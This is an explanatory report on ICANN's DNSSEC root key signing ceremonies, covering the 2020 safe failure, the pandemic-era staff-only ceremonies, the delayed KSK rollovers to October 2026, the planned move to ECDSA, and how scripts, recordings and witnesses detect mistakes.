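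Under the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020), one commenter guessed that somebody had tried to break in. Another had watched the video of the November 2019 ceremony, in which staff needed many attempts to open a safe, and complained that nobody had flagged it for repair. Davies replied that the lock in the video was a different one, that these locks often need several attempts, and that officers had been present on 11 February. The lock that failed was already due for replacement, which was the purpose of the maintenance visit.

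Nobody offered evidence of a break-in, but Davies's explanation of how locks behave can't prove there was none, which is why the footage matters. His slides describe undetected access as the main danger the design guards against, because ICANN can replace the KSK if it knows somebody has reached it.

### What the delay put at risk

When the lock failed, Verisign already had signatures for the root zone through the end of March, 48 days after the planned ceremony. Each set of signatures is valid for 21 days, so the last set would probably have lasted into the second week of April. No user would have noticed a delay of a few weeks.

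Today's 33-day rule, which leaves time to replace a lost key, would have set an earlier deadline of 28 February, 16 days after the ceremony's planned date.

ICANN's other protection was the replica site at Culpeper. To move the ceremony there, IANA would probably have needed three of Culpeper's own seven officers at short notice, rather than the three already waiting. The next Culpeper ceremony, planned for 23 April, would have been too late for the second quarter unless IANA had brought it forward.

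Fixing the safe was therefore the quicker option as long as three officers could wait. Culpeper would have been the better choice if the drilling had damaged the HSMs or taken another week.

### Other faults in the record

Ceremony 40 was the first that ICANN had to reschedule. Davies describes the exceptions of the previous decade as ones that participants solved on the spot. In his view, a ceremony can depart from the script and still be good, provided that witnesses see the departure and the record includes an explanation of it.

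Before 2020, IANA staff had drilled open the deposit boxes of two officers who had resigned. A deposit box is much easier to get into than a safe, and a ceremony can go ahead without one officer's credentials.

After the safe failure, IANA revised its administrative ceremonies to make them more transparent. Its published 2024 procedure has separate sections on box keys that an officer can't produce, box keys that someone else may have seen, and unplanned events. IANA still services the safes around the time of a ceremony. The files of *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, from February 2025, include an annotated script and video of maintenance on one of the safes.

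There is a good case for scheduling such work just before a ceremony, despite what happened in 2020. The officers and auditors are already there to watch, and if a lock is going to fail, it is better to find out a day early than during the ceremony. Finding out a month early would be better still, but that would mean another trip for everyone or fewer witnesses.

### The options ICANN considered in the pandemic

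ICANN had planned to hold Ceremony 41 at Culpeper on 23 April 2020 to sign the ZSK for July to September, bring a new HSM into service and replace two officers. It began to worry about the virus in February. In March, Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Updates*, still expected the ceremony to go ahead as planned, but listed ideas in case it could not, including moving the date or the site, appointing new officers to replace those who couldn't travel, and using the key with fewer than three officers present. The facilities had always allowed for using the key with fewer officers in a disaster, but the rules did not define precisely when staff could do so.

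By late March, Davies was planning mainly for a staff-only ceremony. He told a mailing list for DNS operators that about six people would attend and would need the credentials of three officers. The officers could send their box keys ahead securely, or staff could drill the boxes open.

A subscriber asked whether three officers might be willing to come anyway, with enough protection. Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some had already withdrawn because of personal reasons, travel restrictions or cancelled flights, and that he could not count on a quorum. The officers live far apart so that they can't easily conspire, and in his slides Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in a pandemic.

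ICANN's board considered a more formal plan on 16 April. The minutes (ICANN, 2020) rank four options and specify when to abandon each.

| Option | Where and when | Who would be in the room | When ICANN would move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Culpeper, 23 April | The normal minimum, including three officers from anywhere | When it could no longer be confident of that date |
| B | Culpeper, a later date | Staff and officers based in the United States | If it could not hold the ceremony by 8 May |
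| C | El Segundo | Los Angeles staff and contractors, with no officers | If it could not hold the ceremony by 19 June |
| D | No ceremony; ICANN suspends signing of the root zone | Nobody | Last resort, for the board to decide |

Option B was fragile because only three of Culpeper's seven officers lived in the United States, and all three would have had to come. If each had a 10% chance of dropping out, the chance of all three arriving would be only 73%. In April 2020 the chance of dropping out was surely higher than 10%.

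Option D would have done the most harm. Without new signatures, DNSSEC validation would have started to fail in July. Before then, ICANN would have had to persuade resolver operators worldwide to turn validation off. If it had waited until 19 June to give up on option C, it would have had twelve days to do this before the new quarter. The board called option D highly unlikely, but expected it to cause widespread outages and perhaps fatal damage to trust in DNSSEC.

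By the time the board met, options A and B were already unrealistic, and Davies proposed option C to the directors. They approved it without a dissenting vote.

### Would a ceremony without officers destroy confidence?

Myasoedov (2020) objected sharply to the plan on the operators' list, writing that using the officers' credentials without the officers "will shatter confidence in TCR model". He argued that staff can technically perform any operation without the officers, so the officers' presence is the only reason outsiders have to believe that nobody has misused the key.

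In a reply of 27 March 2020 in the *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* thread, Davies disagreed that confidence depended only on the officers. He pointed to the live broadcasts, the published records and the outside auditors, who had given IANA a clean report every year since 2010. He argued that trust should rest on several overlapping protections, as the physical security does.

Davies has a point, because the officers are not the only witnesses and have never been able to stop a determined group of staff from reaching the key. But the other protections are less independent of ICANN than he implies, because ICANN runs the cameras, chooses what to publish and hires the auditor. The officers are volunteers, and they can normally look at anything in the room, including whatever is outside the cameras' view.

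The board shared some of Myasoedov's concern, and the minutes list a loss of trust in ICANN's stewardship as one of the main risks of option C. Myasoedov conceded that ICANN might have no choice. The two men mostly disagreed about how much damage a single exception would do, and there is no good evidence on this. Davies later called the ceremony a success and reported high interest in the live stream, though that interest does not show that viewers had confidence in the process.

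The decision to hold the ceremony without outsiders in the room was made by ICANN, the organisation they were there to watch. On 6 April, 17 days before the ceremony, an internal ICANN committee revised the practice statement, which governs the use of the KSK, to permit the new options. The procedure did not require a formal public consultation, but ICANN consulted widely, including the officers, Verisign, the auditor and several technical committees.

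### Ceremony 41

Davies kept the original date but moved the ceremony to El Segundo, near the staff who would run it. The move probably meant that El Segundo's officers were needed instead of Culpeper's seven. The Register reported that the representatives were in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States.

Four officers sent in their box keys, one more than the quorum required. According to The Register, the trouble with the safe in February had counted against drilling. Davies (2020), in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, described the officers as already working on the transfer on 14 April, two days before the board's vote. The smartcards themselves stayed in their boxes at El Segundo. The Register quotes IANA's own question-and-answer paper on the method:

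1. Each officer wrapped the key in opaque material, presumably so that nobody could copy its shape through the packaging, and sealed it in a tamper-evident bag.
2. The officers sent the bags to four different staff members in the Los Angeles area, who acted as their surrogates.
3. Each bag was to stay sealed until the ceremony, where its owner could see on video whether it was in the same condition as before.
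4. After the ceremony, staff were to wrap the keys again and give them to four people, who would each arrange a courier separately.

Splitting the keys among four couriers and four surrogates meant that no single member of staff ever had a quorum of them.

Only seven people were in the building, all employees of ICANN or PTI, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020). The Register reported beforehand that they would wear protective equipment and that IANA had needed a waiver to enter the facility. A signing ceremony today normally needs at least nine people, so some of the seven may have had to take on two roles.

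The public could watch on YouTube, as usual. The officers and others who would normally have had a role in the room joined a private Zoom conference, where they could ask questions and interrupt but could see only what the cameras showed. The external auditor was also to watch remotely.

The officers also lost some control. Normally an officer can stop helping at any point, for instance by refusing to hand over a smartcard after seeing something odd. Once the four officers had mailed their keys in April 2020, they could still object, but the people in the room had everything they needed to carry on. The best argument for the method ICANN chose is that it let the officers decide whether to send their keys, a choice that drilling the boxes would have denied them.

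Staff left out the new HSM and the replacement of the two officers. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists a single objective, signing the ZSKs for the three quarters from July 2020 to March 2021. The three signing logs start within 13 minutes of one another. Once the room, the people and the unlocked HSM are in place, signing for two more quarters takes almost no extra effort.

### Ceremony 42 and the stock of signatures

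ICANN gave Verisign the nine months of signatures in stages, keeping the later sets and releasing them on roughly the normal schedule. Pavez, IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced the transfer of the last set on 16 November, nearly seven months after staff had signed it (Pavez, 2020).

The pandemic outlasted the stock of signatures. In December, Pavez (2020) announced in *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* that the board had approved another ceremony on the same lines, again with seven local staff. It took place at El Segundo on 11 February 2021, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 42* (2021) lists signatures for the remaining three quarters of that year. Pavez (2021) reported in *SKR 2021-Q4 has been Transmitted to the RZ Maintainer* that ICANN again held them back. Verisign received the first set on 17 February and the second on 17 May.

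ICANN had now relied for two ceremonies in a row on an arrangement it had presented as exceptional. Ceremony 40 was the last with officers in the room, so for at least a year none of them saw the key in use except on a screen. Culpeper also missed its turn, because three consecutive ceremonies took place at El Segundo.

### What signing ahead buys, and what it costs

At Ceremony 41, ICANN produced nine months of signatures, so it didn't need the KSK again for the rest of 2020, whatever happened to flights, staff or the building.

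Signing ahead did not make the next ceremony less urgent. On 12 February 2020, when the safe was jammed, ICANN had enough signatures for another 48 days. It had the same 48 days left on 11 February 2021, the day of Ceremony 42, so a lock failure that morning would have put it in the same position as a year earlier. Signing ahead and then skipping ceremonies makes the dangerous moments rarer but no less dangerous. To have a permanent reserve, ICANN would have to sign ahead and still hold a ceremony every quarter.

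Signing in advance created a risk, because nobody can revoke a signature on a ZSK the way a CA revokes a certificate. A resolver accepts the signature until it expires or the resolver stops trusting the KSK behind it. Each signature presumably lasted the usual 21 days and was dated for its own slot, so the set for January 2021 would not have worked in June 2020.

Verisign also had to create its ZSKs much earlier than usual, because the KSK can only sign a key that exists. The private key for the first quarter of 2021 must have existed by April 2020, some eight months before Verisign used it. A thief would have had longer to steal it and could then have waited until January to use it.

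ICANN's practice of holding back the later sets was a sensible response to this. A thief with the future ZSK would also have needed the KSK's signature on it, which ICANN held until November. If Verisign had discovered the theft before then, ICANN could presumably have destroyed the unreleased set and signed a new key, but that would have required another ceremony, which the stock was meant to avoid. The protection ended once ICANN released the set, since published signatures are visible to everyone.

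The trade looks right for a one-year emergency, because the alternative was a real chance of having no signatures, and a thief would have had to breach Verisign to exploit the signatures made in advance. It is harder to defend as a permanent policy, and the 180-day limit now rules it out except in a disaster. The long gap between ceremonies also helped delay the replacement of the KSK.

Davies raised more lasting remedies in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, an article posted by Kühne (2020). One was a standby key, which resolvers would trust in advance and ICANN could use if it lost access to the main one. ICANN would have to keep it somewhere the same disaster could not reach, and protect that second place to the same standard. Another was to open more sites, perhaps outside the United States. Officers might then have shorter journeys, but each site would cost money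 and stand idle for longer between ceremonies, giving an intruder more time to work unnoticed and equipment more time to decay. Six years later, ICANN still has two sites, both in the United States.

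## Why did replacing the root key take longer than planned?

Davies's standby key would work only if resolvers already trusted it when ICANN needed it. Even a planned replacement of the KSK is slow, because resolvers must trust the new key first. ICANN carried out the first rollover in October 2018 and planned the second for 2021, but it did not take place until 11 October 2026.

### How a rollover works

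Because the root has no parent zone, the old KSK has to authenticate its successor. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026), an ICANN specialist's talk to Finnish network operators, gives most of the dates for the current rollover.

1. Generate the new key. PTI did this in a ceremony at Culpeper in April 2024 and took a copy to El Segundo in July.
2. Publish it. The public half of the new key, KSK-2024, joined the root zone's key set on 11 January 2025. The old key, KSK-2017, went on signing that set.
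3. Wait. Resolvers that update themselves could begin to trust KSK-2024 on 10 February 2025.
4. Switch. On 11 October 2026 KSK-2024 started signing the key set and KSK-2017 stopped.
5. Revoke the old key. From 11 January 2027 the published copy of KSK-2017 will carry a "revoke" mark, which instructs resolvers to drop it.
6. Delete it. KSK-2017 will leave the root zone on 22 March 2027, and PTI plans to delete the private key in late April.

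The wait comes from RFC 5011, the internet standard for updating trust anchors automatically. When a resolver finds a new KSK in a validly signed key set, it waits 30 days before trusting the key, or for the cache lifetime of that first set if that is longer. According to the standard, as quoted by APNIC, this ensures that the resolver sees the new key in at least two valid sets. If a valid set arrives without the new key, the resolver restarts the wait. The delay protects against a thief who uses a stolen old KSK to introduce their own key, because the thief would have to keep every genuine key set from reaching the resolver for a month.

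KSK-2024 spent 638 days in the root zone before ICANN used it, about 21 times the minimum. ICANN allowed so long because many resolvers don't learn new keys automatically through the RFC 5011 standard. PowerDNS Recursor, a common resolver program, does not use RFC 5011, and its users got KSK-2024 through a software release in January 2025. Other programs follow the standard by default but can still fail. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) warns that a program may lack permission to save the key to disk. A resolver may also lose a key it has learned during a migration or an update, according to Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* (2026) and a Czech notice to operators. A machine set up today from an old disk image that contains only KSK-2017 can't learn KSK-2024 by itself, because KSK-2017 no longer signs the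 root zone's keys.

The long wait also gave ICANN 20 months with something close to the standby key that Davies had suggested. When IANA announced the new trust anchor in 2024, it described the period before October 2026 as a standby, during which it could switch early in an emergency. KSK-2024 was in devices from a different manufacturer, so it would have helped if the old HSMs had failed. It would have helped much less if ICANN had lost access to its buildings, because both keys were at the same two sites.

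### The year lost to unreliable data

ICANN said it aimed to use each KSK for about five years. The first, KSK-2010, was already older than that when staff generated its replacement in 2016. They named the new key KSK-2017 for the year they expected to use it and scheduled the switch for that October.

In the months before, Verisign and ICANN began to receive data on which KSKs resolvers trusted. Under the RFC 8145 standard, a resolver can report this by putting the keys' identifying numbers into its queries to the root servers. A query for the name "_ta-4f66-9728", for example, reports trust in KSK-2017 and KSK-2024, whose numbers, 20326 and 38696, are 4f66 and 9728 in hexadecimal.

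The reports were too confusing and too few to show whether a handful of resolvers or a great many were unready. Some resolvers listed keys that ICANN had never used for the root. Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one the next, which could happen if several resolvers shared an IP address.

ICANN postponed the switch by a year. Wessels and Arends write that the two organisations used the time to study the data and to contact software developers who had not added the new key to their programs and operators who seemed not to have it. The delay was reasonable because nobody had reported any threat to KSK-2010, so using it for another year carried little risk, while a resolver without the new key would have failed after the switch for everyone who depended on it.

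The switch took place on 11 October 2018. In *Measuring the KSK Roll*, Huston (2018) estimated that it had possibly affected 0.1% to 0.2% of users, or four to eight million people if about four billion were online. In the ESNOG slides *Rotacion 2026 de la llave raiz del DNS*, one of the root's crypto officers mentions visible trouble at a medium-sized internet provider in Ireland and software that could validate signatures but not change its trust anchor. Wessels and Arends say that the affected organisations could have prevented the disruptions by preparing better, and that nothing suggested a fault in the mechanism itself. They work for the two organisations that ran the rollover, but the crypto officer's examples fit their account.

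It is hard to say how much the extra year helped, because nobody knows how many users the 2017 date would have cut off.

### Why the second rollover came eight years after the first

| Key | Generated | Signed the root's key set | What ended its use, or will |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | 2010 | 2010 to October 2018 | Replaced by KSK-2017; ICANN revoked it in 2019 |
| KSK-2017 | 2016 | October 2018 to October 2026 | Replaced by KSK-2024; revocation due January 2027 |
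| KSK-2023 | 2023 | Never | ICANN abandoned it when its HSMs neared the end of support |
| KSK-2024 | 2024 | Since October 2026 | In use |

After 2018, ICANN planned to replace the KSK every three years. To switch in 2021, it needed a new key in 2020, but the crypto officers could not travel. The two ceremonies held during the pandemic only produced signatures from the existing key. Face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022.

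ICANN generated KSK-2023 in its Keyper HSMs in the same year that it learned their maker would discontinue them. The maker's support would have ended while the key was still in use, and staff could not have moved the key to another make of HSM. ICANN chose a new supplier and generated KSK-2024 on the new devices instead of running the root on unsupported hardware.

Abandoning KSK-2023 delayed the replacement by roughly a year. The delay would have been longer if the key had already been in the root zone, because resolvers would have started to trust it and ICANN would have had to revoke it publicly before starting over.

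The delays came from a hardware supplier, closed borders and software that other people run, and none of them began with a lost, stolen or misused key. IANA (2026) reported that the auditors of the root KSK had finished their sixteenth consecutive review without an exception, for the period to November 2025, a clean record that covers all the years in which the rollover was late. The auditors examine how PTI controls the key, and PTI can control a key well even when its replacement is overdue.

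The ceremony's design made two of these problems worse. The officers live far apart to make conspiracy harder, but this makes ICANN dependent on flights. The Keyper does not export keys to other makers' devices, which makes the keys harder to steal but also tied the life of the KSK to the life of one product. Both safeguards worked as custody measures, but they caused delays.

### What the readiness data predicted for 2026

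Before the second switch, ICANN had better data than in 2017, but two methods of measurement disagreed badly.

By July 2026 far more resolvers were sending the RFC 8145 reports. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of these resolvers trusted KSK-2024, and that adoption had followed nearly the same curve as for KSK-2017. The share had jumped in February 2025, just after the 30-day wait. These figures count each resolver equally, whether it serves millions of people or a single laptop, and leave out resolvers that send no reports.

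Huston, who runs APNIC's measurements, tried to count users instead. His method uses online advertisements to make people's devices look up specially named test sites. A resolver that supports the "key sentinel" test (RFC 8509) returns a normal answer for a name containing "is-ta-38696" if it trusts key 38696, and an error if it does not. For "not-ta-38696" it does the reverse. Huston's servers then record which sites the device tried to load.

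In April 2026, 14 months after resolvers could first trust KSK-2024, the test detected trust in the new key for under 20% of users behind validating resolvers. Many of the other users were behind resolvers that don't support the test. Even among users whose resolvers appeared to support it, slightly fewer than half seemed to have resolvers with the new key.

Huston thought this improbable and looked for the fault in his method. The test relies on the error code SERVFAIL, which usually sends the device to another resolver. If the second resolver does not support the test, the device gets a normal answer, and the result is wrong. On 20 April he added a fourth test site to improve the measurement. The share of users who seemed to trust KSK-2024 fell from 17% to 12%. The share who seemed not to trust KSK-2017 also fell, although the test for that key had not changed. Another 7% clearly had resolvers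 that did not trust KSK-2024, according to the test. Huston concluded that he could not estimate how many users the switch would hurt.

On 8 October, three days before the switch, he updated his article. According to a note in *Recent Articles* (2026), the new version ended with a list of vulnerable internet providers, whose resolvers still signalled that they had not added the key.

### The switch of 11 October 2026

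KSK-2024 started signing at 14:00 UTC. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, reports ICANN's 15 October announcement that the changeover had finished as planned. ICANN also said it had heard that some systems were affected and was still assessing whether the rollover was the cause.

Four days was long enough for most failures to appear, because resolvers can cache the root's key set for up to two days. A resolver without KSK-2024 could have worked normally until its cached copy expired.

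The outcome suggests that most of the bad results in the user test were noise. Huston believes that about 35% of internet users are behind validating resolvers. If 7% of those users had lacked the new key, the switch would have cut off about 2.5% of everyone online, more than ten times his estimate for 2018. A failure that large is unlikely to have been described as a completed rollover with reports of some affected systems. Some operators may have fixed their resolvers between April and October, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

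A changeover with few reported problems is weaker evidence than it seems that resolvers had picked up the new key. An operator whose resolver starts rejecting every answer can restore service within minutes by turning validation off. Its customers could then reach websites again, but without DNSSEC's protection, and few would notice.

### Revoking KSK-2017

ICANN plans to publish the revoked key for 70 days, from 11 January to 22 March 2027. A resolver that follows RFC 5011 stops trusting a key as soon as it receives a copy marked as revoked, so the 70 days are for resolvers that still have an older copy of the key set in their cache.

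When ICANN consulted the public on its next rollover, which will use the same window, two commenters called the window too short. Others wanted ICANN to keep publishing the revoked key until resolvers' reports showed that few still relied on it. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) responds that cached root records last days rather than weeks. It also cites the revocation of KSK-2010, when the reports at first showed declining reliance on the old key, but traffic then gradually rose again.

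Some resolvers never pick up a key change. In July 2026, seven years after KSK-2010 was revoked, about 3.5% of resolvers still reported it. Huston had put the figure at about 0.5% in March 2025 and suspected that operating-system updates still contained the key. The rise may only mean that different resolvers were reporting.

A resolver that never drops KSK-2017 will keep accepting signatures from anyone who has the private key. Deleting every copy in April 2027 is the only protection ICANN can give that resolver's users.

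### Moving to a different algorithm

The next rollover will be harder because ICANN plans to change the type of signature as well as the key. The root has used RSA since 2010, and ICANN plans to move it to ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves and has much shorter keys and signatures. Current standards recommend ECDSA, and more signed zones now use it than RSA. ICANN confirmed the plan in May 2026 after receiving twelve public submissions. The key that PTI is due to generate on 30 April 2027 will therefore be the root's first ECDSA KSK.

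For about two years the root will carry both RSA and ECDSA signatures, so that resolvers that have only the old key keep working. This makes the root's answers longer. Answers above 1,232 bytes may not fit into a single message, and the resolver then has to repeat the query over a slower type of connection. To save space, Verisign will shorten its RSA zone signing key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. That makes each RSA signature 64 bytes shorter, which is the length of a new ECDSA signature. Verisign estimates that between 1% and 5% of answers will still exceed the limit.

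The smaller key drew the most criticism. Opponents said that it would lower the ZSK's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96, and that the root would have to use these weaker keys for roughly three years. ICANN answers that each ZSK is exposed for only about 110 days, too short a time to break it with present methods. This argument is sound for signatures, because an attacker can't forge them with a ZSK that resolvers no longer accept. ICANN's own Security and Stability Advisory Committee agreed that the reduction was advisable, but recommended that the final plan include an independent estimate of what such an attack would cost. In its reply, ICANN treats the 110-day argument as sufficient.

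Several commenters proposed moving Verisign's ZSK to ECDSA first and the KSK afterwards, so that the root would never need a weaker RSA key. ICANN refused because, between the two moves, the root would break the DNSSEC rule that a zone must be signed with every algorithm it advertises. ICANN expects the well-known resolver programs to tolerate this, but it can't count on old or neglected ones to do so.

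The same concern explains why the root will publish ECDSA signatures for one quarter without the ECDSA keys that verify them, a phase that some commenters wanted to drop. If the keys and signatures were published together, a strict resolver might fetch the new keys, find an older record in its cache with only an RSA signature, and reject it.

The advisory committee asked why both KSKs should stay in the root zone for two years when RFC 5011 requires a wait of only 30 days. ICANN answered that some resolvers have fixed trust anchors, which change only when an operator edits a file or a vendor issues new software, and this can take months or years. It declined to let resolvers' reports trigger the next step automatically because it considers the reports too unstable. It accepted the committee's complaint that the plan has no criteria for extending a phase, and promised to define them.

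Two commenters worried about the spare signatures that ICANN prepares in case it has to reverse a key change, like those from Ceremony 63. An attacker who obtained a set for a phase that ICANN had already left might replay it while its signatures were still valid. The set would list only genuine keys, so the attacker could not use it to forge anything, but it could confuse resolvers in the middle of a change. ICANN says it prepares these sets under existing controls and has noted the concern.

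ECDSA is no safer than RSA against a large quantum computer, if anybody builds one. Huston points out that this doesn't matter yet for most DNSSEC keys because they are in use so briefly. The root KSK is the exception because each one has lasted about eight years, and the switch to much larger quantum-resistant keys could come while a future KSK is in use.

Arends expects a rollover every three years from now on, in 2029, 2032 and 2035, and the 2029 one may introduce the new algorithm. ICANN also had a three-year interval in mind after 2018. On the slide where his timetable reaches October 2026, Arends joked about how unreliable plans are.

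## Do scripts, recordings and outside witnesses catch mistakes and misuse?

ICANN has used the root KSK in ceremonies since 2010, and nobody has reported a theft or a false signature. The ceremonies may be the reason, but the record would look the same if nobody had tried to misuse the key, or if someone had misused it unnoticed. It is more useful to look at what a script, a recording and a witness can each detect, and at the mistakes people have made with these safeguards in place.

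### What a script can catch

Root ceremonies follow long scripts. The one for Ceremony 45 in 2022 was 54 pages, according to Filip. The internal witness follows the script and records each departure from it as an exception, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that has run DNSSEC signing for national domains, uses similar rules. Its administrator reads each step aloud before performing it, and anyone who thinks something has gone wrong should interrupt at once.

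A script lets witnesses who know little about cryptography notice a skipped step or a bag with the wrong number. But they check each action against the script, so if the script is wrong, they will initial the mistake. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling* lists script errors among the causes of exceptions, along with missteps, absent staff and faulty equipment. According to the guide, when an exception occurs, staff consult the attendees and agree on a plan, but the internal witness is the only person the formal procedure requires the administrator to consult.

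Publishing the script early gives outsiders a chance to find its errors. Before Ceremony 29 in April 2017, ICANN circulated a corrected script with the changes marked in yellow, including fixes to typos and formatting (*Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 29 Changes*). IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* recommends that observers read the draft beforehand. Careful readers can spot two contradictory steps much more easily than a missing check that the script's writers never thought of.

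eMudhra blamed its weak keys on a faulty script at a key ceremony. If that is right, a witness who checked only that staff followed the plan would have had no complaint.

### Exceptions at the root, and what the auditors found

Foley (2024), in *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes*, describes problems at El Segundo on 14 February 2024. During a backup, the laptop failed to recognise two USB drives that staff had formatted and tested a few days earlier, so they replaced both with new drives from the facility's stock. The lock on one crypto officer's deposit box was hard to open both times, and people struggled to tell which way the box keys should face. IANA has since added the correct direction to its script templates.

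Ceremonies catch equipment faults like these easily, because the work stops until somebody deals with them. Catching an error that doesn't stop the work depends on someone paying attention, and a comment at the debrief gave reason to doubt that too. Someone said that carbon dioxide had reached a level known to impair thinking at a recent conference, in a room less crowded than the ceremony room. The ceremony room had also felt warmer than usual. IANA promised to ask for a ventilation test and suggested more frequent breaks.

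The root's auditors also use the word "exception", but they mean that a control did not work as it should. Sixteen consecutive audits could therefore end without an exception, even though most ceremonies have at least one in the other sense. An auditor can pass a ceremony in which two USB drives failed, as long as staff dealt with the failure properly and recorded it. Davies similarly considers a ceremony good if participants meet its objectives without improperly disclosing sensitive material and it passes the audit.

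The annual review produces a SOC 3 report, which is short and meant for the general public. It gives the auditor's opinion but not the tests and their results, so an outsider can't tell how closely the auditors examined the laptop, for example. DigiNotar had an audit report only three months before its break-in. The root's audits deserve more confidence than DigiNotar's because outsiders can check parts of them against the published footage and logs.

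### What a recording can catch

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 55* provides 5.2 gigabytes of footage from three cameras at the October 2024 ceremony. The ceremony was scheduled to last three hours, so watching every angle would take about nine hours. The signing laptop's log is 81 kilobytes of text, and the HSM's is 15. A patient reader could finish both logs in an hour or two and would probably learn more about what the key signed than from the footage.

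Cameras can't show what a program does after somebody presses Enter. The logs show some of this, but the laptop writes its own log and apparently records the HSM's log too, so an intruder who controlled the laptop could falsify both. The intruder would still have to make the false logs match the footage.

Footage is useful only if somebody watches it, and at least a few outsiders do. In 2020, for example, a commenter complained about a safe that was hard to open in the video of an earlier ceremony. Investigators could also watch the footage years later, when the participants have forgotten the details. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 49* still has the footage from April 2023, when staff generated KSK-2023, the key ICANN later abandoned.

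DigiNotar's intruder worked over the network, so video of the server room on that Sunday in July 2011 would probably have shown nobody. But it might have shown smartcards in the HSM, and Fox-IT had no other record of when they were there.

### What a witness can check

Under IANA's procedure, external witnesses, including auditors, must have no affiliation with ICANN or PTI. They attest that the ceremony followed the procedure. They can compare the numbers on sealed bags, watch which drive goes into the laptop and listen as somebody reads out a hash.

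When PTI generates a KSK, staff announce the new key's fingerprint to the witnesses. A witness who wrote it down at Culpeper in April 2024 could have compared it with the key that appeared in the root zone the following January. A match would show that ICANN published the key announced at the ceremony, but it would not rule out that someone had copied the private key in the meantime.

A tired person comparing SHA-256 hashes by eye may check only the first few of the 64 hexadecimal characters. Each character has 16 possible values, so an attacker needs about 16⁸ attempts, or 4.3 billion, to make a malicious file whose hash matches the first eight. A modern graphics card can do that in about a second, but matching all 64 characters is not feasible.

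For Ceremony 29, ICANN made the comparison easier by adding the PGP word list. The list has a word for each of the 256 possible byte values, so the hash can be read aloud as 32 words. Even and odd positions use separate lists, so a listener can notice if the reader skips a word or swaps two neighbours. ICANN also added a program to the system disc that compares the hashes of the flash drives. This avoids mistakes caused by fatigue, but the witnesses have to trust the laptop that runs the program.

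### Checking the laptop's software

IANA deals with part of this problem by making the laptop's operating system, COEN, a reproducible build. Two people who build a program from the same source code normally get slightly different files, because of details such as embedded timestamps. COEN's build process removes those differences, so anyone who builds the image should get the same hash that IANA publishes and that participants check in the room. Outsiders can search the source code for a back door, and they would notice if somebody had added one only to the finished image.

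The hash covers the image on the memory card, but the running system can differ from that image. At Ceremony 52, staff changed the program that copies the flash drives just before running it. A participant asked how this was possible when the operating system was read-only. Foley explains that the laptop combines the read-only image with a blank, writable layer in memory. A changed file goes into that layer, and the laptop uses it instead of the original until it is switched off.

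Nothing suggests the change was improper, and it happened in front of witnesses. But malicious software could use the same layer, and the card would still match its hash afterwards.

The hash also doesn't cover the laptop's firmware, the built-in software that starts the operating system. The debrief raised the firmware as a possible route of attack. IANA's main protection is to lock the laptop in the safe between ceremonies, which would not help if the laptop arrived with bad firmware.

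The signing software also runs its own checks, though witnesses see only what appears on the screen. For example, when PTI generates a KSK, the software checks that the key's identifying number and label differ from those of every earlier key, according to IANA's *KSK Software Maintenance Procedure v3.7*.

### Checking the HSM

Witnesses can't look inside the HSM, so they have to judge it by its output. Anyone can verify its signatures, and at present this check also rules out information hidden in them. The root uses a type of RSA signature that has only one valid value for a given key and piece of data, so altering a signature to hide information would make it invalid.

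The root will lose this protection when it moves to ECDSA. For each ECDSA signature, the HSM needs a secret number *k* that nobody can predict. The signature consists of two numbers, *r*, which is calculated from *k*, and

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *r* × *d*) mod *n*

where *z* is the hash of the data, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant of the curve. Anyone who learned *k* could rearrange this to find the private key:

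*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s* × *k* − *z*) mod *n*

A faulty or malicious HSM could therefore leak the key by choosing values of *k* that an accomplice could predict, and every signature would still verify. Some devices compute *k* from the private key and the data instead of choosing it at random. Participants could test for this by signing the same file twice and checking that the signatures are identical. But without knowing the private key, they couldn't check that the device had calculated *k* correctly.

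Key generation has a similar weakness, because a public key doesn't show whether the HSM chose the private key at random. Outsiders could guess eMudhra's keys because they were very small, but they would probably miss a subtler bias that only the device's maker knew about.

### The rules for certificate authorities

Browser makers don't attend most CA ceremonies, so they rely on auditors. The CA/Browser Forum requires a CA that creates a root key to follow a script, either film the ceremony or have an auditor watch it, work in a physically secure place, divide the necessary knowledge between several trusted people, and keep a log. The auditor's opinion must also cover the controls used to keep the key intact and secret.

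ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, published a key generation report on its new roots. Its management wrote that the ceremony's purpose was "to formally witness and document" the creation of the private keys. One of the roots, Root YR, is valid until September 2045, although Chrome's 15-year limit on keys would end its use in that browser sooner.

An auditor who watches a video afterwards can't stop a mistake as it happens. This matters little for a new root key, because browsers don't trust it yet and the CA can destroy it and start again. It would matter more when a CA signs with a root key that browsers already trust. The rules require a person to give a direct command for each of those signatures, but they don't require an auditor or a video.

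### When a ceremony produces the wrong certificate

IdenTrust, a US certificate authority, got one of those direct commands wrong in April 2024. According to the incident report in IdenTrust's *unintended creation of a Root CA certificate*, the operator made a test version of a new subordinate CA certificate on 16 April and checked it with a linter, a program that compares certificates with the rules. The linter found no errors, and IdenTrust approved the certificate for production.

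The real ceremony began at 1:45 p.m. on 29 April, with a witness present. At 3 p.m. the operator entered the wrong parameter into IdenTrust's own software, which could create both root and subordinate certificates. The software signed a second, malformed root certificate with the key of an existing root that browsers trusted. The operator realised this promptly, but the witness noticed the wrong command only just after the software had made the certificate. At 3:05 p.m. the operator started again with the right parameter and got the certificate IdenTrust had planned.

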